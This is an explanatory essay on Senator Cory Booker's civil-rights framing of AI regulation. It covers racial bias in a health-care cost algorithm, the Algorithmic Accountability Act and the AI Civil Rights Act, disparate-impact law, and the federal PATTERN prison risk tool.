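# Cory Booker's civil-rights framing of AI regulation

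## Booker, discrimination law and a biased health-care algorithm

Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, regards it as a civil-rights violation when an automated decision system shuts people out of a home, a job, a loan or medical treatment because of their race, even if nobody intended it. Such a system is software that makes, or heavily shapes, a decision about a person. Booker was mayor of Newark before he entered the Senate in 2013, and he sits on its Judiciary Committee. In *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), a release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, Booker recalled the "real estate steering" that kept Black couples like his parents out of certain New Jersey neighbourhoods in 1969. His parents prevailed with help from local advocates and federal law. Fifty years later, he argued, a family might never learn of the discrimination,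 because a biased algorithm can hide "houses that you never know are for sale".

### Treatment, impact and proxies

A person or organization can break American discrimination law in two ways. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as the people who steered Black couples away did. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

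The main housing statute is the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which prohibits discrimination in selling, renting or financing homes (HUD, Federal Register, 2026). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment. To judge whether a gap in hiring is large enough to matter, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a rule of thumb that no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's (Kusner and Loftus, *The long road to fairer algorithms*, 2020). If an employer offers jobs to 25% of the women who apply, and that is the highest rate, it should offer jobs to at least 20% of the men who apply.

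A gap in outcomes does not by itself settle a case. Under the framework HUD wrote into its rules in 2013, the complainant must first show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate need. If the defendant does so, the complainant can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the need with less harm. This last step matters a good deal for software because a developer can retrain a model and measure how the change affects its performance.

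Unintended bias often enters through a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the one that matters. For example, an employer may want to know who will do good work but have only supervisors' ratings. If supervisors rate women too low, software that learns to predict their ratings will also rate women too low, and it will look accurate when checked against those ratings.

The part of Booker's claim about intent rests on disparate impact, a doctrine that federal agencies have been abandoning. In April 2025 Executive Order 14281 directed them to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group opposed to the change. That December the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions in its rules for Title VI, the part of the 1964 act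 that binds recipients of federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). HUD proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rule in January 2026, and Lehman's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) still described this as a proposal in late April. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went furthest, declaring in a final rule effective 21 July 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

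Agencies cannot repeal statutes, though. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held by 5 votes to 4 in 2015 that people may bring disparate-impact claims over housing. Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) discusses that ruling alongside HUD's proposal. Private plaintiffs can therefore still bring these claims in housing and employment, but they have lost much of the help that federal enforcers used to give them.

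### The algorithm that predicted costs

The best-documented case that Booker has taken up comes from health care, and nobody involved seems to have intended to discriminate. Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to pick candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The trade publication Fierce Healthcare reported in *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias* that Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, had built it. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

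The researchers studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital who were in a particular kind of insurance contract from 2013 to 2015. The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. For each patient and year, the researchers had the algorithm's risk score, the insurance claims that went into it, and health records showing how ill the patient turned out to be. At this hospital, a score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

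The software used a year of claims data (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs) to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital treated predicted spending as a proxy for medical need, which was plausible because sicker people cost more on average. But spending reflects the care people get, and Black patients got less care for the same illness. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to mistrust and discrimination in the clinic, but could not determine how much each contributes.

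A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

A standard check would have missed this. Write *R* for the risk score and *Y* for the outcome that interests us. A score is calibrated across race if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

which means that patients with equal scores have equal outcomes on average, whatever their race. With next year's costs as *Y*, the algorithm roughly passes: at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With illness as *Y*, it fails across the whole range of scores. The prediction was accurate about costs and, for that very reason, biased about health.

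The researchers ran a simulation to see how many places were at stake. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is a benchmark that the researchers calculated in hindsight from illnesses already in the records, not the result of a working algorithm.

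Algorithms that predicted future outcomes removed part of the bias. The team trained three new algorithms, identical except for the quantity each predicted, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table gives their results for patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black share of this group |
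|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the selected group, which accounts for about four percentage points less of total spending. In a disparate-impact case, a complainant would offer this as the less harmful alternative. Whether it serves the same need depends on what the programme is for. If the purpose is to save money, the developer has a real argument for predicting cost, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable. They add that these programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, rather than by cutting every kind of cost, which favours predicting one of the other two measures.

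The doctors' judgement did not make up for the score either. Black patients were 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%.

### The letters of December 2019

The study appeared in October 2019 and prompted inquiries by two New York state agencies. On 3 December, Booker and Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act with him that spring, sent a set of joint letters. According to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, published by Wyden's office, the letters went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency; the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs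 the main federal health-insurance programmes; and executives at UnitedHealth, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna.

In letters quoted in Eddy's *Senators urge health orgs to combat racial bias in AI algorithms*, the senators saw "great promise in using algorithms to sort patients". They did not want the industry to give up on the technology, but they worried that designers and historical data both carry old biases into new systems.

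The senators sent their most detailed questions to the companies. *U.S. Senators Target UnitedHealth, Humana, Aetna, Cigna, BCBSA with Algorithm Bias Inquiry* (Shulas, 2019) reproduces several of them. The senators asked what decisions the algorithms made, how many people they affected and how often they were audited for bias. They also asked each company to commit to halting any biased algorithm where it could, and to paying for a proper investigation and repair where it could not. They asked CMS whether it required hospitals and health plans to submit data on the algorithms they used. They asked both CMS and the FTC how well their existing enforcement powers could handle the problem, and pressed the FTC to commit to an investigation. According to Fierce Healthcare, they wanted answers by 31 December.

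Neither the agencies nor the companies appear to have published a reply, though a UnitedHealth spokesperson thanked the researchers and told Shulas's publication that the algorithm "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." The researchers agreed that it predicted cost well, and they identified that design as the source of the bias. The audits the senators asked about could therefore have missed the problem, because a company could have tested its scores against costs, found no notable racial gap, and truthfully reported that it had found no bias.

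Booker later signed two joint letters on related subjects. In September 2020 he joined Senators Elizabeth Warren and Wyden and Representative Barbara Lee in asking a federal health-research agency to review race-based clinical algorithms, as Warren's office announced in *Warren, Wyden, Booker, and Lee Question the Use of Race-Based Algorithms* (2020). These algorithms use a patient's race as an input, which Optum's software did not. In March 2024 he was one of ten senators who urged federal health officials to stop insurers from using AI, among other means, to keep older and disabled people from getting care. The law firm Akin Gump summarises that letter in *Bicameral Group of Democrats Issue Letter to HHS and CMS* (2024).

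### Federal rules on clinical algorithms

In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a binding federal rule on bias in these tools. It did so under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. One provision, § 92.210, deals with "patient care decision support tools". The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* says that hospitals, insurers and others covered by the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI or other such tools in care. HHS presented this as part of its response to President Biden's executive order on AI.

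In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed those parts in a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) and confirmed that the rest of the rule remains in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list, so it still applies.

The provision's practical value is less clear. The executive order of April 2025 directs agencies to stop enforcing against disparate impact, and an algorithm that predicts cost without using race is almost a pure case of it. Federal action against a hospital over a tool like Optum's therefore looks unlikely for now, even though the provision's text is unchanged. The duty also falls on organisations that receive federal health money, which clearly includes most hospitals but may well exclude a company that only sells them software. In this case, the flaw lay in the seller's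 choice of what to predict.

### Finding the bias and repairing it

A hospital that wanted to comply could copy the method of the 2019 study, provided it had the data. Developers usually keep large commercial algorithms secret, so outside researchers can often document a disparity but have to guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the claims data the algorithm used, its scores, the costs it was built to predict, and the patients' later health. Without the health records, they could have checked the scores only against costs, and the scores would have appeared unbiased. They also finished their analysis before contacting the manufacturer, took no money from it and signed no confidentiality agreement.

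The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers suggested changing only the software's target, from future cost to an index that combined predicted cost with predicted health. With that change, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that other developers may be less cooperative. They could not publish the patient records because of privacy law, so they released their code with a synthetic version of the data. Other researchers can use it to learn the method, but to test another company's algorithm they would still need that company's scores and the health records of the patients it scored.

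## The Algorithmic Accountability Act and the AI Civil Rights Act

Booker has backed two bills that would apply his civil-rights view to automated decision systems across the economy, but Congress has passed neither. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make large companies test their systems and report to the FTC. The AI Civil Rights Act would ban discriminatory use of such systems and let people sue over it.

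Booker introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 with Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat. They rewrote it in 2022 and reintroduced it in September 2023. Wyden introduced the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* in June 2025 with seven cosponsors, all Democrats, including Booker. The legislative tracker LegiScan shows no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the day Wyden introduced it. Clarke's House version went to committee in September 2025.

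Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, first introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024. Booker was one of four cosponsors when Markey reintroduced it as the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* on 2 December. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### A duty to test and report

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* is about critical decisions, meaning those with a serious effect on someone's life. It lists education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing and legal services, and the FTC could add others. A company that uses automated systems for such decisions would have to comply if it met any of three tests:

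- average annual receipts above $50 million
- equity value above $250 million
- use of identifying information about more than a million people, households or devices to develop or run such systems

A software supplier would have to comply at a tenth of those financial thresholds if it expects a company that meets the main tests to use its product. The bill would therefore cover a seller like Optum, which the federal health-care rule may not cover. The bill would not cover most banks or non-profit hospitals, because the FTC has no general authority over them.

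These companies would have to carry out an impact assessment, a documented test of a system's accuracy, bias and other effects, before and during use. Under the 2025 text, a company would describe the process the software will replace, including its known failings. It would measure how well the system performs in trials and in live use, and compare the results by race, sex, age, disability and other traits where it has the data. It would also record where its data came from, what alternatives it considered, and whether people can contest a decision or opt out.

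If the assessment reveals a likely serious harm, the company must "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" it. A company that leaves a harm in place must write down what interest justifies it and why nothing else would serve that interest. In 2019, Senator Ron Wyden's office described the original bill as requiring companies to correct any problems they found, which sounds stricter.

Most of this record would stay inside the company. The FTC would receive a summary before launch and another every year, each including any difference in performance between groups. The public would get a searchable repository and an annual report on general trends. For each system, the repository would have to name the company, the decision, the data sources and the types of metric used, and link to any appeal process. It would not have to include the size of any racial gap, so an applicant could look up how an employer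 measures its hiring software without learning that the software works less well for people of her race.

The release *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Wyden's office, says the bill would give the FTC 75 more staff. The 2025 version of the bill would put at least 50 of them in a new Bureau of Technology and 25 in enforcement. State attorneys general could also bring cases, but individuals could not sue under the Act.

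In the 2023 release, Booker said there were "too many real-world examples" of biased systems, citing hospital software, hiring tools and facial recognition. He said the bill would "hold bad actors accountable", which goes further than its text. A company would break the law by failing to assess its system, report on it or try to repair it, but a biased decision would not in itself be a violation. His description of the 2019 bill as "a key step" towards accountability fits better.

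### A ban on discriminatory use

Unlike the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the AI Civil Rights Act would ban algorithmic discrimination. Clarke's House text of the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* would bar developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it, from selling or using an algorithm in a way that causes or contributes to a disparate impact in people's access to jobs, homes, credit and medical care, among other things. The ban also covers insurance, elections, policing and sentencing. A police force would not count as a deployer, because the bill defines deployers by commercial use, but a company that builds software for the police would count as a developer.

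The legal test closely follows HUD's 2013 framework for housing. A company must justify any gap between groups as necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and it still loses if a less harmful alternative would serve that interest. The bill adds a presumption under which a court may treat the whole algorithm as one practice unless the company proves that its parts are separable, so a plaintiff who cannot see the code would not have to identify the input that caused the gap.

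Companies would first judge for themselves whether their system could plausibly cause harm. If so, they would have to hire an independent auditor before launch. Deployers would check again every year and bring in an auditor if they found that harm had occurred. The auditor could not have worked on the system or have a financial stake in the company beyond the fee. The FTC would receive the full evaluation and eventually publish it, apart from trade secrets and personal data. The bill also directs the FTC to write rules on when people may appeal to a human or avoid the algorithm.

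The FTC could hire up to 500 people for this work. States could seek $15,000 per violation or 4% of a company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. Individuals could sue for triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and companies could not use contracts to force them into arbitration.

### One hiring tool under both bills

Suppose a company with $100 million in annual revenue screens job applicants with software. It passes 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio of the pass rates is

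0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

This falls below the 0.80 threshold in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths guideline. Meeting the threshold would have required at least 48 Black applicants to pass.

The ratio does not reflect sample size. With 100 people in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the software were equally likely to pass both groups. If it had passed 12 of 20 white applicants and 8 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but the gap could easily be due to chance. A low ratio is a reason to investigate and does not prove discrimination.

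Suppose the company investigates and finds that the software penalises gaps in employment history. Without that penalty, the software would pass 58 white and 50 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86, and predict job performance just as well.

Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, the company would have to report the original gap to the FTC and try to reduce it. It could adopt the revised software or explain why it would not. If it ignored the problem, the FTC or a state could take it to court. A rejected applicant could still sue under Title VII, but she would first have to find out about the gap.

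Under the AI Civil Rights Act, the original software would probably be unlawful once the company could use the revised version, which serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. If a court counted each of the 58 rejected Black applicants as a violation, penalties of $15,000 each would total $870,000, so a state could seek the larger revenue-based penalty of $4 million. The applicants could also bring their own claims.

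The four-fifths guideline may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the guidelines containing it unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The office argues that an employer should only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The original hiring tool would probably pass that test.

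The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, though other agencies could keep using them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would not change Title VII, and the EEOC acknowledges that it can issue binding rules under that law only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. It also would not change the AI Civil Rights Act, whose definition of disparate impact contains no numerical threshold.

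### Paperwork, double standards and cost

Critics worry that companies could treat assessments as mere paperwork, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act does not rule this out. Many of its duties apply only "to the extent possible", and a company may record that it lacked the racial data for a comparison. The company also chooses its own measure of success, so the maker of the health-care algorithm could still have tested its scores only against costs. But it would have had to disclose that measure and the alternatives it considered, which might have alerted a careful reader at the FTC to the problem.

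In *AI Civil Rights Act*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replies that "internal checks aren't enough" and points to that bill's independent audits. These would help, but the company would still decide whether it needed an auditor, and would choose and pay the auditor. Even a mediocre assessment has some value in court, though, because it would create records that a plaintiff could demand. The ACLU of Oregon notes that plaintiffs need statistics to prove disparate impact, while companies refuse to disclose their algorithms, calling them trade secrets.

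The bills also hold software to a stricter standard than people. If the company's managers had passed 60 white applicants and only 36 Black applicants before it bought the hiring tool, a ratio of 0.60, the tool would be an improvement, but it would bring audits and new liability that the managers never faced. The company might reasonably go back to having managers screen applicants. Both bills require the company to describe the old process, so regulators could see the improvement, but the AI Civil Rights Act does not make improvement a defence.

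Anti-discrimination laws already cover algorithms, though Clarke argued for extra duties in 2019 by saying that "algorithms shouldn't have an exemption from our anti-discrimination laws". In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) recalls that the employment commission had begun applying existing law to these tools when she chaired it. Booker made a better case for extra duties in 2019 when he warned of "job opportunities that never present themselves", because people cannot challenge a rejection they never hear about. A single product can also repeat the same error at every employer that buys it, and a product is much easier to test than a manager's judgement.

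A more basic objection is to disparate impact itself. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims*, issued in August 2026, argues that almost every practice affects groups differently, so companies can protect themselves reliably only by balancing outcomes by race. The hiring example suggests that this is too strong. Adding points to Black applicants' scores would be disparate treatment, but the company could instead remove the employment-gap penalty for everyone. It would still have chosen between the two versions partly by comparing their racial results. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in 2009 that making decisions because of racial outcomes is itself discriminatory. The Supreme Court's majority did not adopt that view when it upheld disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, but the constitutional question remains unresolved.

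Compliance costs are hard to estimate because the FTC would write many of the detailed requirements. The Algorithmic Accountability Act exempts most small companies and directs the FTC to consider the burden on the rest. The AI Civil Rights Act has no size threshold, so a landlord with a few flats who used tenant-screening software would have to evaluate it and might have to pay an auditor. The Lawyers' Committee replies that people often learn of a harm too late to prevent it. That is a good reason to test software that decides who gets a job or a home, but a weaker reason to delay a tool for holiday rentals, which the AI Civil Rights Act also covers.

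### An unwilling regulator

Both bills rely on the FTC, which now rejects the idea behind them. In the August statement, the FTC announced by a 2-0 vote that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims or treat discrimination as an "unfair" practice under its main consumer-protection law. It also loosened earlier settlements involving car dealers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency "never had authority to impose disparate-impact liability." Either bill would give the FTC new authority, but its leaders would still object on constitutional grounds.

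FTC commissioners also answer to the president more directly than their predecessors did. President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that he could remove commissioners over policy differences. As American Banker reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, only two members remain, both Republicans. An extra 75 or 500 staff would achieve little under leaders who did not want to bring cases.

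The Algorithmic Accountability Act depends especially heavily on the FTC, because its duties on companies come from regulations that the agency must write. If the FTC never wrote them, companies would have no assessments to carry out and state attorneys general would have almost nothing to enforce. Even if the FTC were willing, it would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that, so a bill signed in 2027 might not bind companies until 2031.

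The AI Civil Rights Act would depend less on the FTC than the Algorithmic Accountability Act would. Its ban on algorithmic discrimination is in the statute itself, and states and individuals could enforce it without the FTC, although the right to a human appeal would still need FTC rules. For anyone who shares Booker's aims, the right to sue now looks more valuable than the additional FTC staff.

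Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders that disparate-impact liability survives under many state laws, and both bills would leave state protections in place. Congress could still override those protections through preemption. GovExec's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill* (2025) reported that a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation was circulating again in Congress just as Markey and Booker reintroduced their bill. Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's by name. The order cannot repeal state laws, but the threat of a federal lawsuit may discourage states from passing or enforcing them.

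Colorado enacted the closest state counterpart to these bills in May 2024. Its law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers also had to carry out impact assessments. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. Companies objected to the burden, and in August 2025, before any of them had to comply, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. Even on that timetable, companies would have had barely five months of experience with the law by December 2026, too little to establish whether compulsory assessments reduce bias. Opponents of such a rule can evidently keep fighting it after it passes, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act would give them up to four years between its signing and its effective date.

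## Risk scores and facial recognition in criminal justice

Booker had worked on sentencing and prisons for years before he took up algorithms. The First Step Act, which became law in December 2018, involved both interests. It changed federal sentences and prisons, and it required the Justice Department to build a risk-assessment tool that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and to score everyone in federal prison with it.

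### Booker and the First Step Act

Booker opposed the version of the First Step Act that the House passed in May 2018, which included the risk tool but did not change sentencing. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and 108 other groups warned in a letter titled *Vote "No" on The FIRST STEP Act* that the tool could build racial and class bias into decisions about release. They also objected that the bill did not require independent testing before the tool was used. The letter named Booker as one of five members of Congress who shared many of the groups' concerns.

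It also cited an investigation of Florida risk scores by the news organisation ProPublica as evidence that such tools were wrong about Black people twice as often as about white people. ProPublica had found this for only one kind of mistake, labelling as high-risk people who did not go on to reoffend.

Later that year Booker became an original cosponsor of a Senate compromise. His office says in *Booker Statement on Senate Passage of Landmark Criminal Justice Reform Bill* that he was instrumental in adding its sentencing provisions. A 2010 law had narrowed the gap between sentences for crack and powder cocaine, and one of the provisions extended that law to people already in prison. Booker told NPR (2018) that he had also negotiated with the White House to end solitary confinement for juveniles in federal custody.

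In *Booker Supports Comprehensive Criminal Justice Reform Compromise Introduced Today in Senate*, another release from his office, he said the compromise fixed flaws in the House's plan for reducing reoffending that "risked making racial disparities in our justice system worse." He did not say which changes fixed them. The House text in the Congressional Record (2018) already required the attorney general to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible", so the Senate did not add that duty. Booker was judging the bill before the Justice Department had built the risk-scoring tool.

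### From a prison record to a score

The department called its tool PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, and began using it in January 2020. It is a points table that a person could fill in by hand. It has four versions because the department scores men and women separately and estimates both the risk of any reoffending and the risk of violence.

The men's scale for any reoffending runs from −22 to 109 points. A man under 26 gets 35 points for his age, and a man over 60 gets none. A long criminal history can add as many as 40. Past violence, escapes and recent misconduct add smaller amounts, while courses, job training and drug treatment take points off. A score of 5 or less means minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and 55 or more high.

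Consider a 35-year-old man with a high-school diploma and eight criminal-history points, the measure federal courts use in sentencing. His current offence is not violent and he has no record of violence, escape or misconduct, but he has an untreated drug problem. He gets 21 points for age and 24 for criminal history, and loses 2 for the diploma:

21 + 24 − 2 = 43.

That makes him medium-risk. If he completes two courses, he loses another 6 points and drops to 37, which is low risk. He is already low-risk on the violence version, with 19 points.

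The difference affects how soon he can leave prison. Prisoners whose offences qualify earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. They earn 5 more if they are minimum- or low-risk on both versions and their risk has not risen over two assessments. Over a year of continuous participation, the extra credit comes to about 60 days. The Act also generally lets only minimum- and low-risk prisoners use their credits, unless a warden approves an exception.

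Officials have used the score for other purposes too. When Attorney General William Barr told prisons in March 2020 to consider moving people to home confinement during the pandemic, only those with a minimum-risk score got priority, according to Partnership on AI's *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used*.

### Accuracy and race

The Justice Department's research agency reviews PATTERN. The First Step Act requires a review every year, but the most recent one listed in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* is the *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The researchers tracked 40,293 people for up to three years after their release in the 2019 fiscal year. These people left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the researchers calculated their scores from old records.

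The tool predicts fairly well. It scores a man who reoffended higher than one who did not about 78% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Of the men it rated minimum-risk, 9.6% reoffended within three years, compared with 77.5% of those it rated high-risk. "Reoffended" here means that police arrested the man again, for anything except most traffic offences, or that he went back to federal prison.

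The errors differ by race. The table shows results for men on the version that predicts any reoffending. "Flagged" means medium or high risk.

| Group | Reoffended within three years | Flagged men who reoffended | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.2% | 72% | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 50.0% | 66% | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 42.3% | 66% | 23% | 39% |
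| Native American | 72.4% | 83% | 41% | 25% |
| Asian | 27.7% | 67% | 12% | 37% |

A Black man who did not reoffend was about twice as likely to have had a medium or high score as a white man who did not reoffend either. The National Institute of Justice found that Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with equal scores, so the tool overstates their risk relative to white men's. For Black women the gap was 7.9 points, up from 6.9 in the previous year's group. The tool understated the risk of Native American men by 12.5 points. The version for violence understated Black men's risk relative to white men's, as Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with equal scores to be arrested for a violent offence.

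The agency calls these differences its leading concern about PATTERN. The attorney general had already changed the cut-offs in 2022, which reduced the tool's racial impact but did not eliminate it. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee the Act, including the calculation of time credits, without mentioning racial differences in the scores.

### Why one fairness test is not enough

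An example shows why people can disagree about whether the same tool is fair. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 30 | 12 |
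| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

The tool passes two reasonable tests of equal treatment and fails a third badly. A law-abiding person in the first group is four times as likely to get a bad score as one in the second. Nobody has to use race as an input or tamper with the numbers for this to happen. Write *p* for the share of a group that reoffends, *C* for the share of reoffenders the tool catches, and *V* for the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags must then be

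*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *C*.

If a tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of the people it flags reoffend, but the groups have different reoffending rates, then the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags must also differ, unless it never wrongly flags anyone. To bring that share down to 10% in the first group, the tool could wrongly flag only 5 of the 50 people who don't reoffend. If 60% of those flagged must still be reoffenders, it could flag only 12 or 13 people in total, and would catch 7 or 8 of the 50 who do reoffend instead of 30.

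The National Institute of Justice defends PATTERN this way, quoting researchers who argue that such gaps often reflect the populations more than bias in the algorithm. But different reoffending rates explain only part of the result. If white men reoffended as often as Black men, with *C* and *V* for white men unchanged, the formula would raise the share of white non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 19% to 25%, still far below the 41% for Black men. The tool also catches a larger share of Black reoffenders, possibly just because more Black men score above the cut-off. However, a smaller share of the Black men it flags reoffend, and different reoffending rates do not justify that.

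If a law only required companies to test for bias, the maker of the tool in the example could truthfully report that it had found no difference on two measures. The First Step Act is more specific, because its review compares reoffending among "similarly classified prisoners of different demographic groups", which comes close to testing whether equal scores mean equal risk. PATTERN falls short on that measure, but the Act doesn't limit how large a gap may remain.

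It would be better to require counts, for every group, of how many reoffenders and non-reoffenders were flagged and how many were not. The National Institute of Justice publishes these counts for PATTERN, and anyone can calculate the competing measures from them. Legislators would still have to decide whether it is worse to keep someone in prison who would have done no harm or to risk releasing someone who goes on to hurt somebody. The impact assessments in the Algorithmic Accountability Act would not settle that question either.

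Scores that matched outcomes perfectly could still be biased, because the outcome measured is arrest, which is a proxy for crime. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, PATTERN overstates Black people's risk by more than the review found. The agency acknowledges the concern, and the Bureau of Prisons is working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on convictions.

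At a 2024 hearing, Booker recalled seeing plenty of drug use at Stanford and Yale, where enforcement was "nil to nothing", and contrasted this with communities of colour like his own (transcribed in Gilani, 2024, *Senators Explore AI in Criminal Investigations and Prosecutions*). He was talking about policing in general, but the same difference in enforcement would affect both the criminal histories that PATTERN uses and the arrests it predicts.

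### Booker's hearing on AI and policing

Booker chaired that hearing on 24 January 2024 as head of the Senate subcommittee on criminal justice and counterterrorism. His opening remarks were largely enthusiastic. As mayor of Newark he had brought in cameras, gunshot detectors and licence-plate readers, and he said technology could help police solve more crimes at a time when only about half of American murders lead to an arrest. He also warned about privacy and constitutional rights. He did not mention race in the part of his statement he read aloud, and he submitted the rest in writing. His office's summary in Insider NJ's *Booker Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on A.I*, however, emphasises errors that disproportionately affect people of colour.

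The strongest case for facial recognition came from Armando Aguilar, assistant chief of the Miami police. Miami solved 68% of its murders in 2023, compared with under 45% for most of his career. He cited a Florida International University study that found violent crimes were 66% more likely to be solved when detectives used one of the department's technologies than in similar cases when they did not. These figures are encouraging, but they cover ballistics, cameras and phone forensics as well as facial recognition, so they do not show how much facial recognition contributed.

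Aguilar's department had asked local privacy advocates to criticise its facial-recognition policy, and it adopted several of their suggestions. Officers may not use the software on live video or to identify peaceful protesters. They must treat a match like an anonymous tip, which cannot justify an arrest without other evidence. The department tells defence lawyers when it has used the software.

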